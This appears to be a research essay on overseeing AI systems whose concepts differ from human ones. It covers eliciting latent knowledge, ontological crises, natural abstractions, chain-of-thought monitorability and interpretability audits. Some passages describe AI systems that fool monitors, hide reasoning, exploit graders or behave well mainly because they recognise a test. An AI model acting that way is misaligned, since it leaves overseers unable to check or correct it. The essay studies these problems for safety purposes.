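The drug, the disease and the clearing process were all familiar. Only the proposed link between them was new, as in Swanson's case, so scientists gained neither a new concept nor, strictly, a new object. A result in cultured cells doesn't show that the drug helps patients.

Robin also proposed an experiment to find out why a related drug worked. In the experiment, the cells increased the activity of ABCA1, a gene for a protein that pumps fats out of cells. If that explains the drug's effect, biologists could look for other drugs that act on the same gene.

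## Arguments about oversight when a machine's concepts differ from ours

Biologists could judge Robin's proposals because they already knew every term in them. Overseeing an AI system means understanding, checking and correcting what it does. This is harder when the system relies on a concept its supervisors lack, and how much harder depends on the effort they would need to learn it.

Some concepts are quick to learn. Soon after OpenAI's model used number fields of growing degree to disprove the unit distance conjecture, mathematicians were applying the idea to a different problem. Supervisors can learn a concept like this as they would any new technique, then use it to check the system's work.

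Other concepts might take years to learn, and the chains of theta lifts in the AI proof of the Riemann hypothesis may be among them. A few specialists could then check the work, and everyone else would have to trust them. If learning a concept takes three years and developers release a system with new concepts every six months, even the specialists will be about six systems behind.

A concept might also have no explanation short enough for a person to follow, like a quantity with a million terms that predicts well and connects to nothing else. People could then check only individual results. Nobody has shown that a real system relies on such a concept, and doing so would be hard, because failing to find an explanation does not prove that none exists. Krenn's team could not see why some of its computer-designed detectors work, but it might work this out with more time.

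### The diamond in the vault

The most detailed argument that oversight suffers when a machine's concepts differ from ours is in *Eliciting latent knowledge* (2021), by Christiano, Cotra and Xu of the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit. They imagine an AI system that operates a vault's machinery to protect a diamond. One part of the system, a neural network called the predictor, takes the camera footage so far and a possible sequence of actions, and predicts what the camera will show next. The system then searches for actions whose predicted video people would rate as good.

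Many of these action sequences are too complicated for people to follow, so people judge them by the video. But the camera can show a diamond on its pedestal either because the vault kept the thieves out or because a thief tampered with the camera. The predictor could not predict the footage accurately unless its activations somehow reflected the tampering. Christiano and colleagues want to train a second network, the reporter, to use these activations to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still in the vault?"

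People can supply training answers only for situations they understand, such as those in which a weak AI runs the vault and any tampering is obvious. At least two kinds of reporter would fit these answers. A direct translator works out from the predictor's activations z where the diamond is. A human simulator works out what a person would believe after seeing the actions a and the video v:

translator's answer = T(z)

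simulator's answer = H(a, v)

The training labels come from people who looked at a and v, so a perfect simulator matches every label. If people label 1,000 videos correctly, both reporters score 1,000, and the scores give no reason to prefer either. If people get ten wrong, the simulator copies their mistakes and still scores 1,000, while an accurate translator scores 990. Later, when the system finds a way of tampering that no person would notice, the translator reports the theft, but the simulator reports that the diamond is safe.

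This could happen even if the predictor used only human concepts, since ordinary tricks also fool people, but unfamiliar concepts make the problem much harder to fix. One possible fix is to have a person operate the vault, try to fool other people and then label the footage truthfully. This would expose a reporter that imitates an ordinary viewer, but not one that imitates a viewer who checks for every trick a human could think of. The latter would still miss an attack that exploited an effect in transistors that no human knows about.

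AI assistants could teach people about that effect, which would work well if it were quick to learn. Christiano and colleagues worry that the teaching could take far more computing than training the predictor did. In their example, a future version of AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, might take much less computing to train than a system that can also explain why a protein folds as it does. They want a method that needs only a little more computing than training the predictor alone.

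A more speculative proposal is to search directly for the change to people's picture of the world that would most improve their predictions. But the picture that predicts best might contain nothing that corresponds to "diamond" or "thief", so people who adopted it could predict the video and still not know whether the diamond was there. An ontology is the set of categories in which a person or system describes the world, and working out how the machine's categories correspond to human ones is called ontology identification. Christiano and colleagues worry more about messy mismatches that may have no short explanation than about tidy ones, such as a machine that describes everything in atoms.

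They also considered penalizing complicated reporters. This might favor a translator, which needs only something like a dictionary, over a simulator, which has to contain a whole model of how people reason. But the dictionary may have to grow with the predictor while the model of people stays the same size, so the simulator could be simpler if the predictor is large enough. Penalizing computing time seemed more promising, and they could not rule out that some version would work.

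These failures are all hypothetical, because Christiano and colleagues reject a method as soon as they can describe one plausible case in which it fails. They show that training could produce a human simulator, but they don't estimate how often that would happen.

People also would not need to understand how the tampering worked, because an honest "no" from the reporter would be enough for them to reject the plan. On this view, a concept that nobody can learn is dangerous mainly because nobody can confirm that the reporter has translated it correctly.

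Later proposals try to avoid the translation. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* describes rewarding reporters whose answers differ between two worlds that look identical on camera, one with the diamond and one without. A human simulator would give the same answer for both. However, a reporter might earn this reward by responding to some irrelevant hidden difference. The center's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* instead proposes looking for anomalies in how the predictor reaches its prediction. If the predictor normally predicts a diamond because nobody has touched it, but now does so for a different reason, people could reject the plan without knowing the new reason, though they would probably reject some harmless plans too.

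### Goals in outdated categories

A change of ontology can also affect the machine's own goals, as de Blanc (2011) argued in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*. Suppose programmers tell an agent to keep a room at a certain temperature, and define temperature by the movement of atoms. If the agent replaces classical physics with quantum physics, its new ontology may not contain atoms as clearly defined objects, which would make it unclear how to apply the goal.

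de Blanc represents a goal as a function U that gives every state in the old ontology a score. To carry it over, he looks for a map φ that gives the probability that a new state s corresponds to each old state o. The agent can then score the new state by

Σ φ(o | s) × U(o)

In his example, an agent wants to stand on the rightmost square of a corridor that it believes has four squares, then learns that there are five. A program searched for ways to match the old squares to the new ones so that both versions of the corridor gave similar predictions about what the agent would see and where its moves would take it. In the best match it found, each end corresponded to the same end as before, and the new middle square was about half the old second square and half the old third. The agent kept its goal, because the right end still scored 1 and every other square 0.

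A different goal would have translated less well. If the agent had wanted to stand on the second square from the left, the same map would give the new second square a score of 1 and the middle square about 0.5, even though nobody had decided that standing in the middle was half as good.

de Blanc calls the method ad hoc and says it would take too much computing for large ontologies. An agent could avoid the problem if its goal referred only to its sensor readings, which keep the same form when its theories change. He rejects this because the readings are only a proxy for the world and the agent may manipulate them. A vault that aims for a good video instead of a safe diamond has the same fault.

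De Blanc's argument applies most directly to agents with hand-written goals. Developers mostly shape language models with examples and rewards, so these models may contain no explicit goal that could become undefined. But the rules people want them to follow still use human categories. People's own concepts have also changed. For example, people still wanted warm rooms after quantum mechanics changed how physicists described matter, and de Blanc suggests studying how people manage such changes.

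### How a new concept can help

If two diagonally opposite corners are removed from a chessboard, 31 dominoes that each cover two neighbouring squares cannot cover the remaining 62. Showing this by trying out arrangements would take a very long time. But the two missing squares have the same colour, which leaves 32 squares of one colour and 30 of the other, and every domino covers one of each. Anyone who has thought of using the colours can check the answer in seconds, and a machine that came up with a concept like this would make its supervisors' work easier.

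A new concept can also help people describe a failure they had missed. KataGo was already stronger than professional Go players when a program trained to attack it revealed that it misjudged large rings of stones. KataGo's developer could then add ring positions to its training, and researchers could measure how well the fix worked. The fix was incomplete, but people knew much more about where KataGo was unreliable.

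People have to learn the concept to get this benefit. Been Kim, John Hewitt and colleagues at Google DeepMind argue in *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability* that language models should do the teaching. In their approach, agentic interpretability, a model takes the initiative in a long conversation, works out what its user knows, and uses this to help the user understand the model more accurately. The idea draws on the psychologist Lev Vygotsky, who thought people learn most from tasks slightly beyond what they can do alone. A language-model version of AlphaZero might detect that a player understands sacrifices but struggles with complex positional play, and set suitable puzzles. The grandmasters who studied AlphaZero's solutions didn't have a tutor like this. New words for machine concepts could also make these lessons easier.

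Kim and colleagues' example of a chess tutor that might shorten years of study to months is hypothetical. They also concede that models have little insight into why they behave as they do, and that conversation can fail to reveal important behaviour, especially if the model is deceptive. They think inspecting the network directly may suit high-stakes safety work better.

They also suggest combining the two approaches in what they call "open-model surgery". Researchers would alter part of the network while questioning the model, then compare its explanations with the observed effects. A deceptive model would have to keep its explanations consistent with evidence from inside its own network.

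The vault example suggests that if developers reward a teaching model for explanations that users find convincing, they may get something like a human simulator, which gives people the answers they expect. The test that Kim and colleagues propose, in which people predict the machine's judgement on new cases, should catch a convincing but false explanation, at least if it includes cases where the explanation goes wrong.

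If no person can learn a concept, perhaps another machine can. *Agentic-imodels* (2026) describes statistical models designed to be readable by AI agents, but does not settle how readable they are to people. An agent that could read such a model might warn people about the model's errors, but people would then have to decide whether to trust the agent.

### The natural abstraction hypothesis

The world partly determines how often people will meet concepts they cannot learn. The natural abstraction hypothesis, which Wentworth (2021) set out in *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis*, is that the world favours certain concepts. Very little of an object's detail affects anything far away from it. A gear consists of a huge number of atoms, but its rotation angle is enough to predict the rest of the gearbox, because noise wipes out the other details. Wentworth hypothesises that low-dimensional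 summaries like this angle are the concepts people use, and that a wide variety of learning systems will arrive at roughly the same ones.

If so, a machine's unfamiliar concept will usually be one that people haven't needed yet. Someone who has never seen snow has no concept of it, but can learn it from only a few examples.

Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, give the idea an exact form. Let X₁ and X₂ be two parts of the world, and let Λ be a concept that explains what they have in common. The concept is natural if it meets two conditions:

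- Mediation: P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) × P(X₂ | Λ)
- Redundancy: Λ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂)

Mediation means that once you know Λ, you can learn nothing more about one part from the other. Redundancy means you can work out Λ from either part alone. The temperature of a gas at equilibrium nearly meets both conditions. You can measure it in any region, and once you know it, you can learn almost nothing about the motions of molecules in one region from those in a distant one.

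Suppose that a person and a machine make the same predictions about X₁ and X₂, and that the concepts of both satisfy mediation. Wentworth and Lorell prove that the person's concept Λ is guaranteed to be a function of the machine's concepts, whatever they are, exactly when Λ is natural. If Λ is natural, X₁ and X₂ each determine Λ. The machine's concepts account for everything X₁ and X₂ share, so they determine Λ too. Conversely, the machine might use X₁ itself as its concept, so the guarantee holds only if X₁ alone determines Λ. The same applies to X₂.

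The result also holds approximately. Suppose someone tosses a coin of unknown bias in two batches of 1,000. The majority, heads or tails, is nearly always the same in both batches. Any concept that fully explains the connection between the batches must therefore leave, on average, at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about the first batch's majority, compared with one bit for a single toss of a fair coin.

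This is encouraging for the vault, because a stolen diamond leaves traces in many places besides the camera. A machine whose concepts account for how those traces are related should contain the answer in some form, but it may not be one that anyone can use. *Natural Abstractions* (2023), a critique of the research programme, points out that the theory ignores how much computation it takes to extract information. Some functions scramble a message so thoroughly that nobody can feasibly recover it, even though the scrambled version completely determines the original. The theorem therefore does not solve ontology identification.

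When a concept is unanticipated, a more basic problem is the assumption that the person and the machine make the same predictions. If a new concept improves the machine's predictions, people who lack it will disagree with the machine in exactly the cases where the concept is useful.

*Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures*, a 2024 post by the theory's developers, shows that near agreement in predictions is not enough either. Its example is a channel that carries a million bits. One agent is almost sure that the output copies the input, and another is almost sure that the two are unrelated, but each gives the other's view a probability of about 2^(−50). By a standard measure, their predictions are only about 50 bits apart, which is as much evidence as 50 heads in a row gives that a coin is two-headed rather than fair. Yet the natural concept for one agent contains a million bits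 about the channel, while the other's is empty. The developers later proved a bound for one way of constructing the concepts, but called the bound mediocre.

Which concepts count as natural also depends on how you divide up the world. If two particles are always on the same side of a line, the position of either one tells you which side they are on. If you instead describe them by their midpoint and the distance between them, only the midpoint tells you the side, so that information is no longer redundant. *Natural Abstractions* notes that physicists often use both descriptions. It adds that some of the theorems cover only infinite distances, even though a gear's rotation is an irrelevant detail to someone as far away as another galaxy. As of 2023, no theorem showed that learning systems converge on natural concepts.

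Separately trained networks converge on similar concepts to some extent, but the evidence mostly concerns things people already have words for. The evidence from people is mixed. Commenters on *Testing the Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* point out that some ancient cultures had no concept of zero, and that people today may lack concepts that would be just as natural to a future machine. One describes traditional Polynesian navigators, who track the position of a third, sometimes imaginary, island relative to the stars while sailing between two others. Some anthropologists thought the third island was an emergency refuge. Western researchers eventually made sense of the method, which suggests that people can learn such concepts, though slowly. A machine's concepts may be harder to learn, because the navigators and the anthropologists had the same kind of brain and a machine does not.

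Even a natural concept may be too large for a person to hold in mind. Wentworth's example is the DNA sequence typical of a kind of tree. Biologists can still refer to it, estimate it and reason about what it predicts. Supervisors might likewise learn when some machine concepts are active and what depends on them, without fully grasping the concepts.

### Checking without understanding

If software can verify a result, people don't need to learn the concepts behind it. Lean's checkers could accept a proof of the Riemann hypothesis before anybody could explain it, but people would still have to agree that the formal statement expresses the hypothesis.

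A specification can be wrong even when every word in it is familiar. Suppose the specification for a sorting program requires only that its output be in ascending order. A program that always returns an empty list satisfies it. The specification also has to require that the output contain the same items as the input, and a person has to notice if this requirement is missing. Noticing this is easy for lists, but it would be impossible if the specification used concepts the person did not understand. De Blanc similarly argues that programmers can write goals by hand only in an ontology they comprehend.

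Few of the questions that matter for alignment, the effort to make AI systems do what people want, have a specification of this kind:

| Question | Can people state it so that software can check it? |
|---|---|
| Does this program sort every list correctly? | Yes |
| Can this agent's code write to files outside its own folder? | Yes, given an accurate description of the operating system |
| Does the predicted video show a diamond? | Roughly, but the video is only a proxy |
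| Is the diamond in the vault? | Not in terms of the predictor's activations, until someone solves ontology identification |
| Is the system telling people what it knows? | Not without a precise definition of what it knows |
| Will this plan leave people better off? | No, because people disagree about what that means |

Software can prove some useful facts about code, such as that an agent cannot write outside its own folder. That proof holds regardless of which concepts the agent uses, but it does not stop the agent from writing something false in a file it is allowed to change.

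For questions about the world, Wentworth hopes that natural abstractions would let people define things like trees and cars precisely enough for a machine. Christiano and colleagues, whose aim is more modest, think that honest answers to clear-cut questions, such as where the diamond is, may be enough to define acceptable goals even for a very powerful system. Both approaches require someone to find what in the network corresponds to a word like "diamond", and a proof checker cannot confirm that they have found the right thing.

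## Evidence on whether people can still follow what models are thinking

A language model's visible reasoning is the nearest thing people have to the reporter in the vault example. Developers often have a second model read this text and flag anything suspicious. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) called this a unique opportunity to catch an intent to misbehave, but warned that it may be fragile. People can also look for unfamiliar concepts in the text, because a model that reasons in human language has to put its ideas, at least roughly, into words people know.

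### Why people can read the reasoning at all

Models write readable reasoning partly because they were pretrained on human text, which includes worked solutions, and partly because they need to write down intermediate steps to solve some problems. A transformer passes each token through a fixed number of layers, which limits how many steps it can take in sequence before it produces the next token. If it writes down an intermediate result, it can start the next step from there. For example, if a model is asked for the atomic number of the element named after the planet that William Herschel discovered and cannot make all three connections in one pass, it can write "Uranus", then "uranium", then "92".

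Reinforcement learning can weaken a model's habit of reasoning in readable language, because it usually rewards only the final answer. The Chinese company DeepSeek saw this in 2025 with R1-Zero, which it trained by reinforcement learning without first showing it examples of reasoning. The model's reasoning mixed languages and was hard to read. For its next model, R1, DeepSeek added a reward for the share of words in the intended language, which made the reasoning more readable but the answers slightly worse.

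*Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) lists several other pressures that act more directly on the reasoning. If developers penalize reasoning that a monitor dislikes, a model may learn to leave things out of the text without changing what it does. The same network writes the reasoning and the answer, so habits that training rewards in answers can spread to the reasoning. Developers may also accidentally show the reasoning to graders, as both OpenAI and Anthropic have done. OpenAI presented evidence that its mistake had not damaged monitorability (how well a monitor can tell what a model is doing). Redwood Research, an independent safety group, reviewed OpenAI's analysis and mostly agreed with it.

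### Ordinary words in odd senses

In September 2025, researchers from OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, published *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*. They read the raw reasoning of o3, an OpenAI model trained by reinforcement learning, and found ordinary English words used where they made little sense. These included "disclaim", "overshadow", "illusions", "vantage" and "marinade". Another, "watchers", seems to refer to whoever might be checking the model's work.

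If "illusions" appears in the middle of a plan, a monitor can't easily tell whether the model intends to deceive someone, the model is dismissing a mistaken idea, or the word means nothing.

Simple measures miss this kind of drift. In July 2026, Jacob Davies and Oliver Guest recommended that developers report what share of a model's reasoning is in human language, but a string such as "disclaim illusions overshadow" would score 100%. A revised version, *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026), asks instead for a rating of how easily a person can follow the reasoning.

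The odd words have at least three possible explanations. A word may have acquired a meaning that no existing word covers, which would be a sign of a new concept. It may be shorthand for a familiar phrase, as "QED" is for people. Or it may be a meaningless habit, which reinforcement learning could easily produce. GRPO, for example, applies an attempt's advantage to every token in it. If "marinade" happens to appear in several correct solutions, training makes it more likely along with the steps that mattered, and the habit persists unless it lowers the score.

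The best evidence I would weigh here points both ways, so it helps to see the experiment.

In *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought*, Arun Jose (2025) studied 14 reasoning models. Most of those trained by reinforcement learning, except Claude models, wrote some passages that neither people nor monitoring models could follow, then gave clear final answers. When Jose made one model answer using only the legible parts of its reasoning, its accuracy fell by 53%, which suggests that the illegible passages helped it answer correctly. That figure may overstate their contribution, because cutting an illegible passage can also remove ordinary steps mixed in with it. When a model answered the same question many times, its less legible attempts were no more accurate, which fits better with the illegible passages being a habit.

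A more direct test would delete or replace one word at a time and let the model continue. If deleting "overshadow" makes no difference, the word is a habit. If deleting it hurts performance but a plain phrase works just as well, it is shorthand. A word would be a good candidate for a new concept only if deleting it hurts performance and no plain phrase works as well, and even then the researchers might have missed the right phrase.

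### Reasoning without writing

Models also rely less on writing out their reasoning. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested how hard a mathematics problem models can solve without writing any steps, measuring difficulty by how long a strong competition student would take. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems at the 40-minute level, approximately, according to the Chinese news site ifeng. No model AISI had tested before could solve problems beyond about the six-minute level. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) at AISI write in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that some of the properties that make models monitorable are weakening faster than they had expected.

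Redwood Research's *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* covers more than mathematics, with 43 benchmarks. A model's time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, at which it succeeds half the time. Researchers usually estimate it by fitting a curve such as

success rate = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^b)

where t is how long the task takes a person, h is the time horizon and b sets how steeply success falls. If h is 30 minutes and b is 1, the model succeeds on 75% of ten-minute tasks and 25% of ninety-minute tasks.

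The team later ran Astra on 37 of the benchmarks. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* puts its horizon at probably 15 to 40 minutes, but possibly anywhere from 8 minutes to an hour. The range is wide because Astra scored at least 98% on ten of the benchmarks, and so few failures give little information about where it would start to fail regularly. The team had predicted that horizons would pass 7 minutes by 2028 and reach about 30 by the end of the decade, so even with this uncertainty, Astra is probably years ahead of that forecast.

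Jeffrey Wang, Aiden Low and colleagues at OpenAI looked for the causes in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026). They found that models reason better without writing when their base models have lower perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text:

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) × Σ log pᵢ)

Here pᵢ is the probability the model gave to the i-th of N actual tokens. A model that always gives the right token a probability of 1/8 has a perplexity of 8, and one that always gives it 1/4 has a perplexity of 4. Pretraining mainly aims to lower perplexity, so developers get more silent reasoning as a by-product of improving models. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, a LessWrong post by draganover (2026), collects further evidence of this correlation.

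Wang, Low and colleagues found that some changes in architecture have the same effect. One possible example is a looped transformer, which runs its activations through the same layers several times and so performs more steps before producing each token. Press reports say that Astra is one, but Davies and Bearman note that OpenAI has not categorically confirmed this. *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (2026) compared two models at four and eight loops on eight tasks, and found that changes in monitorability were not significantly correlated with changes in the length of the reasoning. The length of a model's reasoning may therefore not show whether its monitorability has changed.

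Silent reasoning doesn't have to involve concepts foreign to humans. A student who does algebra in her head uses the same algebra as one who writes it down, and AISI used problems that students can solve. Redwood Research suggests that silent reasoning might drift further from human thought because human text no longer constrains it. That is plausible, but a time horizon measures only how much a model can do without writing out its reasoning, not which concepts it uses.

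### What a monitor can learn from the text

A more direct measure is whether a monitor that reads the reasoning can work out what the model did. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) describes 13 evaluations in 24 environments. Some plant a hint and check whether the monitor can tell that the model used it. Others ask which theorem a model relied on, or whether it cheated on a coding task. The main score, called G-mean², is

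share of real cases caught × share of innocent cases cleared

A monitor that catches 80% of the real cases and clears 90% of the innocent ones scores 0.72. One that flags everything scores 0.

In almost every setting, monitors given the reasoning did much better than those given only actions and answers, and longer reasoning was easier to monitor. Monitorability did not fall materially during two large reinforcement learning runs, though OpenAI warned that larger runs might be different. Nine months later, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reported that Astra was less monitorable than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and less likely to include incriminating information in its reasoning.

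The results on controllability, meaning how well models follow instructions about what their reasoning may contain, are less consistent. OpenAI found in March 2026 that models were poor at this, and that further training after pretraining made them worse. In November, Wang, Low and colleagues found that reinforcement learning and model-written training data can make them better. AISI found that recent models are better at it than earlier ones, but struggle to sustain it over tens of thousands of words. Controllability is also an uncertain guide to monitorability, since *The First Few Tokens Matter* (2026) found across 12 models that the relationship between the two depended on the task and the evaluation. AISI also found that recent models got past a monitor more often than earlier ones in simulated tests.

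Models seem to have become harder to monitor recently more because they leave reasoning unwritten than because they use words people cannot understand. OpenAI saw no evidence that Astra concealed reasoning inside unrelated text. Davies and Bearman report that Google DeepMind found Gemini 4 Argon harder to monitor than its predecessors but described its reasoning as "legible, informative, and free of spontaneous obfuscation". However, these are mostly the developers' own evaluations, which outsiders cannot easily repeat.

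Some of the decline may be reversible. Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, describe rewarding reasoning for the information it carries about the model's own output. For a question x, reasoning c and output y, that information is

log₂ (p(y | x, c) / p(y | x))

If reading the reasoning raises the probability of the output from 1/8 to 1/2, the reasoning carries 2 bits. Averaged over many cases, this is the mutual information between reasoning and output. The researchers tried the reward on three models that had earlier been deliberately trained to be harder to monitor, and all three became easier to monitor. The reward does not guarantee readable text, because a private code could also carry a lot of information, but monitors did benefit in these tests.

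### Looking inside the network

Tomek Korbak, then at OpenAI, wrote when Astra came out that monitoring visible reasoning "has no good substitute now", as The Stack reported. The main candidate for a substitute is studying the network's activations. For *Loss of Oversight* (2026), Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues at AISI interviewed 25 experts, who disagreed about how far models use non-human concepts and how much it matters. The AISI team judged methods for examining networks' internals promising but not yet mature enough to make up for losses of oversight elsewhere. Simple probes are already in some commercial use.

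These methods have shown auditors things that the text did not, such as whether a model recognizes a test. Sometimes the text is enough. In one AISI test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered the possibility that it was being tested in 96% of runs. But Claude Sonnet 4.5 mentioned this possibility in only about 13% of transcripts from an automated audit in 2025, so Anthropic's researchers examined which internal features had grown during training. They found several that responded to fake or suspicious scenarios. When they suppressed features of this kind, the model behaved worse in some tests. This suggests that its good behaviour depended partly on recognizing the tests, although suppressing a feature can have other effects.

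In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues trained a model to exploit flaws in the systems that score answers, and to keep this secret. They then asked four teams to find out what was wrong with it. The three teams with access to the network and its training data succeeded, one of them with the help of sparse autoencoders. The fourth team could only chat with the model, and failed. The training data also contained clues, so the experiment does not show how much the successful teams relied on the network's internals.

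Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025) traces how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. One group of features estimates the total roughly, another works out that the last digit is 5, and together they give 95. When asked how it got the answer, the model described carrying the one, as schoolchildren learn to, which is what a system imitating human explanations would say. The actual method was different, but its parts were familiar and people understood it easily once they saw it. The researchers said their approach gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

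Other researchers train a language model to answer plain-language questions about another model's activations, much as Christiano and colleagues hoped a reporter would. *Activation Oracles* (Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) tested such models, called oracles, on four tasks, including some in which the other model was hiding a fact it had learned in training. The best oracles beat or matched every earlier method on three of the four tasks. But an oracle answers just as fluently when it is wrong, so auditors need another way to check its answers. Oracles also learn from questions and answers in ordinary language, so they are probably biased towards familiar concepts, as the labels for sparse autoencoder features are.
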